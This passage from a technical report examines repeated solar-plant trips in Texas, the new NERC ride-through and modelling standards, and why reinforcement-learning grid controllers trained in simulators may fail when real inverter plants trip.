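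Only Plant G/H had made a change that let it ride through. Loss of synchronism must have tripped it in 2021, because that cause tripped 389 megawatts at two plants and Plant B accounts for only 150 of them. Plant B also had its loss-of-synchronism protection disabled but still tripped, so the change may not fully explain G/H's success. One of these two plants was the farthest affected plant from the 2021 fault. If that was G/H, distance may have helped it.

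### How well do the explanations fit?

Old equipment is a poor explanation. Ric O'Connell of GridLab, a nonprofit that studies the grid, told E&E News that people had come to expect such problems from old plants in California, but that the Texas plants were "all pretty brand new".

A much more likely explanation is that the guidance was voluntary. At five of the nine plants with repeated losses, the owner had made no relevant change by June 2022. In its follow-up to the first event, NERC's working group said its guidelines were among the most downloaded, but the industry was not adopting them comprehensively. It cited obstacles such as the need to change transmission companies' connection requirements and tariffs.

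But Texas also had binding rules. When a plant failed to ride through a disturbance, ERCOT required its owner to investigate and propose a repair with a reasonable timeline. Some of these plants tripped again before their owners had carried out the repairs.

ERCOT had contacted the owners of the plants with repeated losses after the first event, so lack of awareness can't explain those losses. It may explain some of the losses at other plants. The working group found that solar owners often don't notice abnormal performance, and that operators usually investigate only when many plants fail at once. In the 2023 survey, owners of about 4,000 megawatts of capacity in one region reported no accidental trips at other plants with inverters from the same manufacturers, even though the same equipment had been involved in earlier disturbances.

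The mandatory standard in force, PRC-024, did not make up for this. It covered only voltage and frequency protection, so an auditor could approve a plant's settings without checking for loss-of-synchronism or dc protection. The working group wanted a standard based on plants' performance instead of their documentation. Even among the settings PRC-024 covered, the 2023 survey found about 5,200 megawatts of larger plants with inverter settings inside the "no trip zone". *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from MRO, the regional entity for the Midwest, attributes many modeling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigor.

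#### Waiting for the manufacturer

Some owners could not make the repairs themselves. NERC's slides show that changing the fast overvoltage protection or the overcurrent control required a technician from the manufacturer on site. The inverters came from TMEIC, Power Electronics and KACO. Power Electronics had firmware for the dc voltage problem after the 2021 events in California, but had not rolled it out in Texas by June 2022. TMEIC made the overcurrent change only for owners who requested it, and had still not approved the software in January 2023.

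The owners of Plant N/O and Plant F widened the protection settings without knowing what had caused the 2022 losses. At Plant N/O, 38 of 166 inverters reported an overfrequency trip, but the table that translated the fault codes was wrong. At Plant F, commands from the plant controller had overwritten the inverters' logs. The inverter manufacturer KACO had also gone out of business.

Slow support only partly explains why the causes came back. Plants B, I/J and M finished most of their repairs within five months of the second event, but had not done so in the 13 months after the first. Checking the changes also took time. When the second fault occurred, the owners of C/D and I/J were still modeling a change to prevent overvoltage. Such modeling is meant to catch harmful changes, but the plants kept their old settings while it went on.

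#### Layered protections

An inverter trips as soon as one of its protections acts, so the record of an event may not show which others would have acted a moment later. If every protection responded to the same quantity, such as a phase jump of d degrees, the plant's limit would be

d(plant) = min(d1, d2, d3, …)

where each term is the smallest jump that triggers one of the protections.

At Plant B, the manufacturer's loss-of-synchronism protection would probably trip at a phase jump of 10 degrees, and the phase-jump protection was set to 15. Disabling the first would therefore have raised the limit by only about 5 degrees, an approximate figure because the two functions measure the angle differently. After the second event, the owner of Plant B disabled the phase-jump protection too, and other owners raised it to 35 degrees. The new limit at these plants depends on which protection would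 trip next. A complete settings file could show an investigator all of these limits at once, rather than one at a time as disturbances trip the plants.

Plants K/L and M also lost output for another reason after one cause was fixed. The repair may not have exposed the new cause, because a different fault can trigger a different protection first. C/D and I/J tripped on overvoltage in 2021 and on phase jumps in 2022, although their owners had changed nothing in between.

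Some layers of protection are necessary. TMEIC could not raise its overcurrent threshold without risking damage to the electronic switches, so it had to develop controls that prevent the current spike. UL 1741, a certification for inverters, required the phase-jump protection, but neither the transmission grid nor the inverter needed it.

### Side effects of the repairs

Several owners reduced the voltage-support gain, or k-factor, from 2 to 1. In simplified form, the inverter adds reactive current of

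ΔI = k × ΔV

when the voltage drops by ΔV. In a dip to 0.7 pu, the added current falls from 0.6 to 0.3 pu. This makes an overvoltage less likely when the fault clears, but it also halves the plant's support for the grid during the fault. Gravois lists this change as made or planned at seven of the 14 plants, although nobody had studied its effect on the whole system. In January 2023, ERCOT said it would not extend the change to other plants for the time being.

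Following an alert could also backfire. The plant whose inverters lacked backup power appears to be Plant K/L. Its owner had turned off momentary cessation in response to a NERC alert, although the inverters depended on it. The owner then turned it back on, and the inverters should now recover within a second of a voltage dip. They still provide no reactive support during the dip and will not ride through large phase jumps, so the plant does not meet ERCOT's ride-through requirements.

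The repair at C/D and I/J replaced tripping with a shorter interruption. The plan raised the instantaneous overvoltage trip setting to 1.4 pu, but the inverters go into momentary cessation above 1.25 pu.

Most of the repairs also made the existing models wrong, so owners had to submit new ones. In November 2022, ERCOT still needed to set deadlines for those submissions. The two plants that received the dc firmware update didn't need new models because their existing ones had never included the dc side.

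### Has performance in Texas improved?

ERCOT expected the planned repairs to address 1,633 of the 1,711 megawatts of solar output lost in 2022, or about 95 percent, but only another fault could test that forecast. ERCOT also planned to contact every plant in Texas with inverters from the three manufacturers, including plants that had not failed.

The record since then is encouraging, because ERCOT reported no ride-through event of 500 megawatts or more in 2025. After the first Odessa event, it had developed tools to find smaller events, which should have made a large one harder to miss. But false frequency readings still reduced some plants' output, a problem ERCOT traces back to the Panhandle event of March 2022.

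Repairs probably contributed to the smaller losses, but a year of milder faults, or of faults far from large plants, would have a similar effect. Huang's *Grid Transition and Performance* describes a project to install synchronous condensers in West Texas. These are rotating machines that support the voltage without generating power, and ERCOT expects them to limit how many generators a single fault affects. That would reduce losses even if no inverter settings had changed.

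More batteries are a weaker explanation. They can limit the drop in frequency after a solar plant trips, but they do not reduce the megawatts the plant lost. They could help by supporting the voltage near a fault, but they are also inverter plants and can fail too.

The 2026 events give mixed evidence. The preliminary loss of 214 megawatts on July 4 followed four faults, two of them on all three phases, so mild faults cannot explain why the loss was not larger. On June 30, the loss was 401 megawatts, 336 of it immediately after the fault. Moore and Valles report that two of the plants had failed before and were still working on repairs. These appear to be a solar plant that lost 37 megawatts and a wind plant that lost 43. ERCOT reminded owners that having a repair plan does not excuse them from the operating requirements in the meantime.

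Many improvements may not have been made yet. ERCOT's stricter ride-through rule, NOGRR245, took effect in October 2024, according to GridMonitor's *Meeting Summary* (2024). But a participant in ERCOT's February 2026 meeting said that owners were waiting for the rule's review process to finish before changing their equipment, which would mean the rule was delaying some repairs.

The improvement is also not continent-wide. The western grid lost more than 900 megawatts in each of two events in 2024, and in 2026 WECC staff still called such losses a "persistent and material reliability risk", according to ERCOT.

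A fairer measure of progress would be the share of nearby output that plants lose in a fault. The seven plants that reduced output on June 30 had been producing 1,484 megawatts and lost 27 percent of that. This figure overstates the failure rate because it includes reductions that ERCOT may have ordered and leaves out plants that rode through the fault, including two that ERCOT had contacted.

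## What do the new North American rules require, and what do they leave out?

The new rules require owners to keep their inverter plants connected during ordinary faults and to supply models that match the equipment. Unlike NERC's alerts, they are mandatory. But they exempt some existing plants, and several of the rules take effect only in 2028 or later.

They come from Order 901, which FERC issued in October 2023. It directed NERC to write standards for IBRs in four areas:

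- **Data sharing:** planners and grid operators receive the data and models they need.
- **Model validation:** someone checks those models against the equipment and against measurements.
- **Studies:** planning and operational studies take account of how IBRs behave.
- **Performance:** plants stay connected and support the grid during disturbances.

NERC had to file the standards in three batches, one due each November from 2024 to 2026. The performance standards came first, then the data and model standards, and then the study standards (Henry, 2026, *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*).

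### How the standards fit together

The approved standards form a loop, which is easiest to follow from the moment a fault occurs:

1. **PRC-028-1:** Recorders that the owner has installed capture the plant's response.
2. **PRC-029-1:** The plant has to ride through the fault if voltage and frequency stay within a defined zone.
3. **PRC-030-1:** If the plant's output drops unexpectedly, the owner has to find the cause and correct it.
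4. **MOD-026-2:** The owner verifies the plant's model against its settings, validates it against measurements and gives it to the transmission planner.
5. **MOD-032-2:** Planners collect the models and build the shared case for the whole grid.
6. **MOD-033-3:** At least once every 24 months, each planning coordinator compares a simulated local disturbance with the real one.

If the last comparison fails, engineers can go back to the recordings and look for the plant whose model is wrong.

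PRC-029-1 closes a gap in PRC-024, which covered only voltage and frequency protection. PRC-024 now applies to synchronous machines and some older types of wind turbine. For IBRs, PRC-029-1 requires the owner to ensure that the plant's "design and operation" keep it connected, with exceptions for clearing a fault, documented hardware limits and some sudden changes in phase. Outside those exceptions, a trip by any protection breaks the rule, including a trip on dc voltage.

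The standard also allows a plant to trip if the voltage leaves the normal range more than four times within ten seconds. In 2016, some South Australian wind farms stopped at the third dip within two minutes. Under PRC-029-1, a plant that stopped after three short dips would need a hardware exemption.

The dates in the table come from ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) and NERC's *FERC Order No. 901 Summary of Milestone 3 Standards Development Update*. The bulk electric system (BES) consists of the larger facilities that NERC's standards have traditionally covered.

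| Standard | Subject | FERC approval | Compliance dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Recorders | Feb 2025 | In stages, including 2026 and 2027 |
| PRC-029-1 | Ride-through | Jul 2025 | Oct 1, 2026 for BES plants; Jan 1, 2027 for smaller registered plants |
| PRC-030-1 | Unexpected losses of output | Feb 2025 | Oct 1, 2026 |
| MOD-026-2 | Plant models | Feb 2026 | First duties in 2026 or 2027; complete by Jan 1, 2030 |
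| MOD-032-2 | Shared model data | Feb 2026 | Apr 1, 2028 |
| IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8 | Model data for grid operation | Feb 2026 | Apr 1, 2029 |
| MOD-033-3 | Validation of grid models | Feb 2026 | Complete by Jan 1, 2030 |

For older plants, the ride-through requirement takes effect in two steps. A BES plant that was operating before April 1, 2025 needed a compliant design by October 1, 2026, but the rule on its performance applies only as its recorders become available. This is reasonable, since a ride-through failure is hard to prove without a recording. But the plants that failed at Odessa in 2021 and 2022 are all in this older group, so the performance rule may apply to them later than to new plants.

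NERC has also told its enforcement staff when they can be lenient about the design requirement. According to ReliabilityFirst, manufacturers and vendors have so few qualified staff that some owners may miss the deadline. Owners had the same difficulty with repairs after the Odessa events.

Engineers usually check a design by simulating it, so the check relies on a model that may not match how the plant behaves in the field. In ESIG's *Deep Dive NERC PRC-029 Implementation Updates* (2026), EPRI proposes using the simulated tests in IEEE 2800.2, a new voluntary guide to checking plants against the IEEE 2800 standard. EPRI also notes that PRC-029-1 resembles IEEE 2800 but leaves out some important details of how a plant should perform. Participants in the same forum were asked how to establish a plant's limits when its EMT model is missing or inaccurate.

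### Exemptions from ride-through

If an existing plant's hardware cannot meet the ride-through limits, its owner has until October 1, 2027 to claim an exemption. The exemption ends when the owner replaces that hardware.

FERC (2025) approved the standard in Order 909 and told NERC to clarify what evidence owners need. It also asked NERC to consider two more groups: projects already under development and plants connected through high-voltage direct current (HVDC) links. NERC responded with a revised standard, PRC-029-2.

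The revision allows four kinds of evidence: the vendor's documents, a written engineering analysis, test results, and operating experience backed by an analysis. The drafting team decided against listing specific documents because it thought a list would raise more questions.

The revision also treats the hardware behind a limitation as an integrated system. If a wind turbine's converter cannot ride through a deep dip and no compliant replacement fits the turbine, the exemption covers the whole turbine, including its tower and foundation. In another of the team's examples, the owner replaces failed converters in 10 percent of a plant's turbines with compliant ones, and the whole plant remains exempt. This spares owners from replacing working equipment, but it leaves the plant with two kinds of turbine that respond differently to the same fault. A model with a single equivalent turbine might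 represent neither correctly.

A project under development qualifies only if the developer signed both the interconnection agreement and the contract for the limiting equipment by set dates. This protects developers who bought equipment before they knew the final rules.

The HVDC exemption concerns resistors called choppers. When a fault on the main grid blocks power from an offshore wind farm, for example, the choppers turn the surplus energy into heat. PRC-029-1 in effect requires them to do this through an unlimited number of ten-second periods, which no resistor can do. The revision lets the plant stop once the choppers reach their thermal limit, provided they can absorb the link's full power for at least two seconds. For a 1,000-megawatt link, that is 2,000 megajoules. A fault that blocked all the power for 50 milliseconds would send 50 megajoules to the choppers, so they could handle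 40 such faults before they had to cool. Only two generator connections in North America use this technology or are being built with it.

The total effect of the exemptions will not be clear for years. NERC must assess it in a filing due around April 2029, 18 months after the period for exemption requests ends, according to NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting*.

### The dispute over EMT models of old plants

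MOD-026-2 requires owners of registered IBRs to supply both a positive-sequence model and an EMT model. Plants that enter commercial operation before the standard takes effect are "legacy" plants. Their owners do not have to supply an EMT model if the transmission planner has not identified the plant as needing one, or if the manufacturer no longer supports one.

Six grid operators, including ERCOT, MISO and PJM, supported the standard but asked FERC to remove the exception for unsupported equipment. Their main objection was that the exception shifts work to planners, who have neither the owner's knowledge of the plant nor access to it. They argued that planners cannot accurately assess a grid with many inverters using positive-sequence models alone. The definition of a legacy plant also includes projects still in the connection process. The operators expected that manufacturers would have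 less reason to maintain EMT models for a plant's whole life, and that owners would have less power to demand it.

NERC replied that owners without the manufacturer's help would have to reconstruct the model from extensive tests, at great cost. To learn how the plant responds to large disturbances, they would have to stress it deliberately, which could endanger the grid. NERC suggested that planners use generic EMT models with parameters from similar plants. It also expected the number of exempt plants to shrink as they were replaced by new plants with EMT models.

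In February 2026 FERC sided with NERC, accepting the arguments about cost and risk and finding that the operators had not shown a significant threat to reliability. It expected the exception to have a limited effect because owners who use it must document that the manufacturer has ended support, and all other owners must still supply a model when the planner needs one. FERC also gave weight to NERC's judgment as the certified standard-setter.

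The argument about stress tests is convincing, because a test severe enough to reveal a hidden trip could also disconnect the plant. The suggestion to use generic models is weaker. It contradicts NERC's own 2023 guideline, and parameters from a similar plant would not show what is installed at the plant being modeled.

The operators' point about incentives applies mainly to plants that already exist or will connect soon. A plant that enters operation after the standard takes effect cannot use the exception, even if its manufacturer later drops the model, so its owner has good reason to require lifetime support in the purchase contract. FERC's order gives no estimate of how many legacy plants lack support, so it is hard to judge how much the exception matters.

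### New connections and smaller plants

FERC's Order 2023, which reformed the connection process, partly addresses the operators' concern about projects still waiting to connect. Under the tariffs it covers, the developer of an inverter plant must provide a validated EMT model if the transmission company chooses to perform an EMT study. FERC made clear that MOD-026-2 does not remove this duty. However, the duty does not help with plants that connected earlier.

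NERC has also extended registration to smaller plants. The new category covers IBRs outside the BES that connect through a shared system at 60 kilovolts or more and have a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes. Two 12-megavolt-ampere solar farms that deliver power through the same substation could therefore both count, although neither reaches the capacity threshold alone.

FERC approved the registration criteria in June 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025). The first standards were to apply to these plants from May 15, 2026. They included the older version of the rule on shared model data and, in Texas, a rule on frequency response, according to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. ERCOT reported in July that NERC had completed the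 registration, with roughly 800 entities across the continent and 32 generators in Texas.

Coverage is still incomplete. Texas RE's *October 2025 NERC Activities Spotlight* (2025) listed about 20 standards, besides those on cybersecurity, that NERC would have to modify before they could apply to the new category. Plants below the threshold remain unregistered. Order 901 instead makes transmission owners and distribution companies responsible for supplying data on them.

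### What was unfinished in December 2026

PRC-029-2 narrowly failed a ballot in the spring, then won 88 percent approval in July, although the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that the council voted against it. The revision passed its final ballot on August 7, three weeks before it was due at FERC.

The study standards were due on November 4. According to Henry, the planning standard, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot in July. The two operational standards, TOP-003-9 and FAC-011-5, had passed a ballot by mid-August but still needed a final one. FERC does not appear to have approved any of these standards, or PRC-029-2, by early December.

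The study standards could help even where plant models are poor. WECC's *901 Update* (2025) says that planning assessments should include ride-through performance and operators should use information about IBR performance to set stability limits. If recordings showed that several plants had tripped together, an operator could plan for that loss before anyone had corrected the models.

The EMT study standard, FAC-002-5, is further behind. NERC had planned to ballot a revised draft in September 2026 together with changes to MOD-032, but put the project on hold. In November, NERC proposed extending similar modeling requirements to data centers, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. Local rules still largely determine whether a new plant undergoes an EMT study.

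A related change may make moderate failures less visible. In June 2026, FERC approved a rule on reporting IBR events, but ERCOT notes that the reporting threshold for its system rose from 500 to 800 megawatts. The first Odessa event would still qualify, but the 401-megawatt event of June 2026 was below both thresholds. NERC is also reviewing the threshold for its voluntary event analysis program this year.

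### Which causes of mismatch do the rules reach?

The rules deal most directly with wrong settings. MOD-026-2 requires owners to compare the model's parameters with the plant's documents, which should reduce mismatches like those in NERC's 2024 worksheets. But the comparison relies on those documents being correct, and nobody could confirm that at the Utah plant, which had two conflicting records. NERC's advice on firmware updates remains voluntary.

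The rules are less reliable at finding protections that are missing from a model. EMT models can include the fast functions that tripped plants at Odessa, but the definition of model validation does not specify how severe the measured disturbance must be. A model without a trip function can perfectly match a plant's response to a mild fault. FERC's order also mentions no numerical accuracy limits like Australia's, so two planners could reach different conclusions about the same mismatch.

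PRC-029-1 can remove some of these errors by leading owners to disable unnecessary protections. This does not work for protections the hardware needs, or for plants with exemptions, whose models still have to show when the plants will trip.

The shared grid models should also improve, because MOD-032-2 makes data collection more consistent. The operating standards require models consistent with those used for planning, so an error in a model file could now affect more studies. MOD-032-2 allows planners to accept only standard library models, so the limitations of those models may persist in some regions.

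MOD-033-3 provides a check that does not depend on the plant owner, but it requires few comparisons. FERC counted 62 planning coordinators and about 1,800 generator owners. If every coordinator did the minimum, comparing one local disturbance with its simulation every two years, there would be 31 comparisons a year, although each could involve many plants.

Rooftop solar is mostly outside the rules. Planners will receive better data on it and will have to include it in their grid models where it matters, but the standards don't require households to ensure that their inverters ride through a fault or to prove that they match a model.

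PRC-030-1 can also make owners fix failing components like those in the Panhandle wind turbines, but only after the failures have contributed to an unexpected loss of output.

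## What does this record imply for controllers trained and tested in simulation?

Good results in simulation are weak evidence that a controller will handle a real fault, because models of inverter plants are least reliable during faults. This is a particular concern for controllers fitted by machine learning, usually through trial and error in a simulator. Researchers are developing these learned controllers to regulate voltage and frequency and to stop failures from spreading across the grid.

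### How a controller learns in a simulator

Trial and error on a real grid could cause a blackout, so the controller practices in a simulator. Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025), in *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, trained one to damp oscillations on two small test grids. Each round of training, called an episode, works like this:

1. The simulator starts the grid in a random state, up to 5 percent away from normal.
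2. The controller reads the state of the grid and adjusts the plants' set points for voltage and power.
3. The simulator calculates how the grid responds over the next fraction of a second.
4. A formula turns the response into a reward, which is higher if the grid is closer to normal and the controller has intervened less.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward of each action, and the training program shifts the controller toward actions with better predictions.

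Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. On the larger grid, the controller acted every 0.3 seconds, up to 300 times per episode, for about 5,000 episodes. That is up to 125 hours of simulated operation, which took about eight hours to compute.

Every reward in this method comes from a simulator built on the grid's equations, so an error in those equations affects what the controller learns. Nadeem and colleagues call the method "model-free" because the controller is never given the equations themselves. They warn that a controller trained on a simplified grid may be unstable on a more detailed one.

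### Can the simulated plants trip?

Three other studies train controllers for frequency, voltage or general grid security. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, trains a controller to hold frequency steady by adjusting the output of 48 plants. The controller learns from 12 hours of simulated records of a conventional controller instead of by trial and error. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains controllers on random changes in load. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) trains controllers for solar generators to copy the solutions of an optimization program.

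| Study | Inverter plants in the simulator | Trip functions | Field data in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeem and colleagues | Grid-forming solar and wind plants with detailed control loops | None described | None |
| Shamseldein | 14 wind plants that use the standard library converter block | None described | None |
| *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* | None described; load changes stand in for changes in renewable output | None described | None described; representative load patterns were not available |
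| *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* | Solar generators with adjustable reactive power | None described | None described; simulated voltages with added noise |

Nadeem and colleagues tested a short circuit on a power line that was cleared at one end after 50 milliseconds and at the other after 200. The controller damped the oscillations that followed. But solar and wind plants supplied about 63 percent of the power on that grid, and the result assumes that they all stayed connected, whereas the plants that failed at Odessa tripped during much shorter faults.

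Shamseldein tested the loss of 20 generators, apparently one at a time, but the simulator forces generation to match demand at every step. The frequency therefore stays near 60 hertz whichever controller is used, which hides the main consequence of losing a plant. Of 20 simulated line outages, only one produced a result. Shamseldein attributes the other 19 failures to the solver, not the controller. That may be right, but those outages remain untested.

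Including trips in a simulation can change whether a controller appears to work. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) tests a hand-tuned controller that uses a data center's batteries to hold up its internal voltage during a grid fault. At one setting, the voltage stayed at about 0.90 pu for 0.3 seconds, then fell below the trip threshold, and the data center tripped. A model without the trip would have shown only a slightly low voltage.

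### How model error limits the simulated result

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much a controller's performance can change between the simulator and the real system. Suppose that, in every state the controller visits, the simulator's probabilities for the next state and reward are wrong by at most ε. The error is measured as total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the total reward over H steps always lies between 0 and 1, then

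|J(real) − J(simulated)| ≤ Hε

where J is the expected total reward.

To see why, imagine running the grid and the simulator from the same state. One can pair their random outcomes so that they diverge at any given step with probability at most ε, so the chance that they diverge within H steps is at most Hε. Their total rewards are the same unless they diverge, in which case they differ by at most 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the result in two similar stages, first comparing whole sequences of states and then adding up the errors at each step.

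With ε = 0.001 and H = 300, the number of steps in Nadeem and colleagues' longer episodes, the gap can be as large as 0.3. A controller that scores 0.95 in simulation might score as low as 0.65 on the grid. If ε is more than 1/300, the formula allows a gap greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma in which the gap grows with the square of the horizon, because it limits the reward at each step instead of the total. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original version can greatly overstate the gap, because it counts more errors than the total probability allows. Correcting for the same kind of overcounting in the example gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 0.26 instead of 0.3. However, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites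 evidence that the dependence on the horizon is inherent, so better mathematics alone won't remove it.

Total variation can also penalize a small error as heavily as a large one. If neither the grid nor the simulator has any randomness, simulating a voltage of 0.951 pu when the real value is 0.950 pu counts as a complete error, just like missing a trip. The lemma is therefore more useful for trips than for small numerical errors.

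The main difficulty is that nobody knows ε during a fault. The limit is the sum of the errors at each step, so one large error can make up most of it. Suppose the error is 0.0001 in each of 299 calm steps and 0.5 in the fault step, because the real plants trip half the time and the simulated ones never do. The limit is then about 0.53, but tests in calm conditions would find only the 0.0001. In the Odessa fault, the error was close to 1 for the six plants whose models showed no notable loss in playback.

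### What 10,000 simulated faults can show

Some published tests are small. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) report that their controller stabilized a simulated grid in all 24 trials, which covered five faults from training and three new ones. With no failures in 24 independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 12 percent. The limit would be higher if repeated trials of the same fault are not independent.

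More trials lower this limit, but only for the simulated grid. The following example uses invented numbers. A controller survives 10,000 simulated faults, so its simulated failure rate is probably below 0.0003. But there is a 1-in-20 chance that the model omits a trip that occurs in 1 of 20 real faults, and the controller fails whenever that trip occurs. This adds

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

to the expected failure rate, more than eight times the limit from the simulations.

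| Simulated faults without a failure | Limit on the simulated failure rate | Added by the possible missing trip | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The sum is only a rough guide because it combines a statistical limit with an average. The average covers a 95 percent chance that the model is complete, so the missing trip adds no failures, and a 5 percent chance that it is incomplete and the controller fails in 5 percent of real faults. Running more simulations cannot show which case is true.

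A 1-in-20 chance of a missing trip may be too low for a grid with many inverter plants, since NERC found that modelers commonly omitted several protections. It could be too high for a single plant with a thoroughly checked model. The disturbance reports can't be used to determine the right probability, because investigators chose plants that had failed.

Emergency controllers have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) tested one on a simulated 118-bus grid. It succeeded in 97.8 percent of 1,000 episodes, compared with 97.0 percent for running every generator at half its maximum output. Another 100,000 episodes would make both figures more precise but would not test whether real plants would stay connected.

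### Training can exploit errors in the model

Training reinforces the actions that earn the most reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulator lacks the 1.25 pu overvoltage trip from Odessa. A controller might learn to order a burst of reactive power after a fault because this restores the voltage fastest. The simulated voltage briefly overshoots and then settles, but on the real grid the overshoot trips the inverters.

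By the simulation lemma, the simulator may overestimate the trained controller's performance by up to Hε and underestimate a better controller's by the same amount. So even if training finds the best controller in the simulator, that controller may do worse on the grid than the best available one by up to 2Hε. In the earlier example, the loss could reach 0.6 instead of 0.3.

New behavior also takes the grid into states that engineers have not checked. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning includes a version of the lemma for simulators fitted to data. In that version, the error has a second term, which grows as the trained controller behaves less like the one in use when the data were recorded. Similarly, a plant model that matches recordings made under today's controls may be wrong under a controller that pushes the plant harder.

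Discarding failed simulations could make exploitation worse. Nadeem and colleagues end a training episode without any learning if the solver cannot find a solution. Some of these failures may be numerical, but others may occur because the simulated grid is collapsing. In those cases, the controller receives no penalty for the action that caused the collapse.

None of these studies documents a learned controller exploiting a trip missing from its simulation, so for grids this risk is plausible but unobserved. Limiting the controller's actions reduces the risk. Nadeem and colleagues, for example, allowed changes of at most 5 percent in voltage set points and 10 percent in power set points. However, developers have already produced a similar result without machine learning by submitting models of idealized plant controllers that suited ERCOT's tests.

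#### Do conventional controls have the same problem?

Engineers also use these models to design conventional controls, so a trip missing from the model can lead to design errors there too. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator-trained controller as "just as susceptible" to model error as a model-based one. It adds that robust control, which guarantees performance despite uncertainty, covers only uncertainties that fit the form its mathematics requires. Those are unlikely to include a trip that nobody knows about.

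This is a good reason not to hold only learned controllers to a higher standard. The stability proof for Nadeem and colleagues' conventional controller applies only to the modeled grid. In practice, though, many conventional controls have two advantages over learned ones. They have been used in the field for years, and they have few enough parameters for an engineer to see what each one does. A new conventional controller tuned automatically in the same simulator would have neither advantage.

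### Random parameters cannot replace missing logic

Trainers often try to prepare a controller for model errors through domain randomization, which means changing the simulator's parameters at random during training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says the aim is to make the range of simulated environments broad enough to include the real one.

Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, can work well when the model has the right equations but the wrong numbers. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, one with fixed parameters and one with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 percent. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the controller trained on fixed parameters earned an average reward of 440, and the one trained on varied parameters earned 643. The test used the same simulator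 as the training, but *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also credits the method with successful transfers to real robots.

For inverter plants, randomization could cover many of the mismatched settings that NERC found. If the model contains a low-voltage trip but its threshold is uncertain, the trainer can vary the threshold between, say, 0.4 and 0.9 pu. But if the model has no phase-jump trip, varying its droop, inertia and voltage settings will never make the simulated plant trip on a phase jump. *World Models* (2026) likewise notes that randomization varies the parameters of a simulator whose basic structure may be wrong. According to *Physical AI* (2026), even methods that adjust the range automatically vary only the parameters someone has selected.

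Shamseldein's results suggest that a controller may not be safe even when the grid's parameters are within its training range. The training data covered inertia values from 3 to 8 seconds, but the safety check rejected 99.9 percent of the controller's proposals when the test grid had an inertia of about 4.1 or 5.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 percent at 3.1 seconds. Shamseldein explains that the controller had specialized in the low-inertia grid.

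#### Adding random trips

A trainer can prepare a controller for logic missing from the plant models, without knowing the cause, by disconnecting simulated plants at random during faults. The controller has to learn to keep the grid stable when plants trip. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, but the pattern of trips matters.

In June 2022, 14 solar plants near Odessa lost output after a single fault. If each of 50 simulated plants had an independent 5 percent chance of tripping, 14 or more would trip together in only about one in 10 million faults. A controller trained in that simulation would almost never encounter such an event. The simulation should therefore sometimes trip plants with the same manufacturer or firmware as a group.

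Random trips also do not depend on what the controller does, so training with them can teach it to survive a loss but not to avoid causing one, as in the overvoltage example. To learn to avoid causing losses, the controller needs a simulator with at least an approximate trip function that responds to voltage, phase or current.

### One model behind many tests

Several tests provide much less protection if they all use the same model. If three independent checks each miss a dangerous controller one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if the checks share a plant model that has a 1-in-20 chance of lacking the relevant trip, all three will miss the controller at least one time in 20.

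Shamseldein's controller has a safety check that reviews each proposed action and switches to a conventional controller if it predicts a problem. This is useful for mistakes the check can detect, but the same simulation software supplied the training data, the safety check and the final test. A trip missing from the software would therefore be missing from all three. The check also represents the whole grid as a single rotating machine, so it cannot detect swings between regions, as Shamseldein acknowledges.

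If controllers at many plants were trained in one simulator, a single fault could expose the same weakness in all of them, much as one manufacturer's settings tripped inverters at several plants in Texas.

A shared simulator lets researchers compare their controllers fairly, and correcting its model improves every later test. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with major transmission operators, calls more realistic simulators a necessary step before deployment. A controller's final test should still use a setup whose errors differ from the shared simulator's, such as a manufacturer's EMT models or real equipment connected to a simulated grid.

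### Slow and advisory controllers

Some learned controllers don't have to respond to faults. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) covers a controller that relieves overloaded lines and abnormal voltages while curtailing as little power as possible. Its training uses power-flow calculations, which give the grid's steady state. A trip after 0.2 milliseconds does not directly affect whether a line is overloaded in normal operation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) also uses a simulator of power flows and thermal limits.

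Such controllers can also advise human operators instead of acting alone. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) applies this kind of approach to distribution networks and criticizes most existing methods for lacking explicit safety mechanisms during training.

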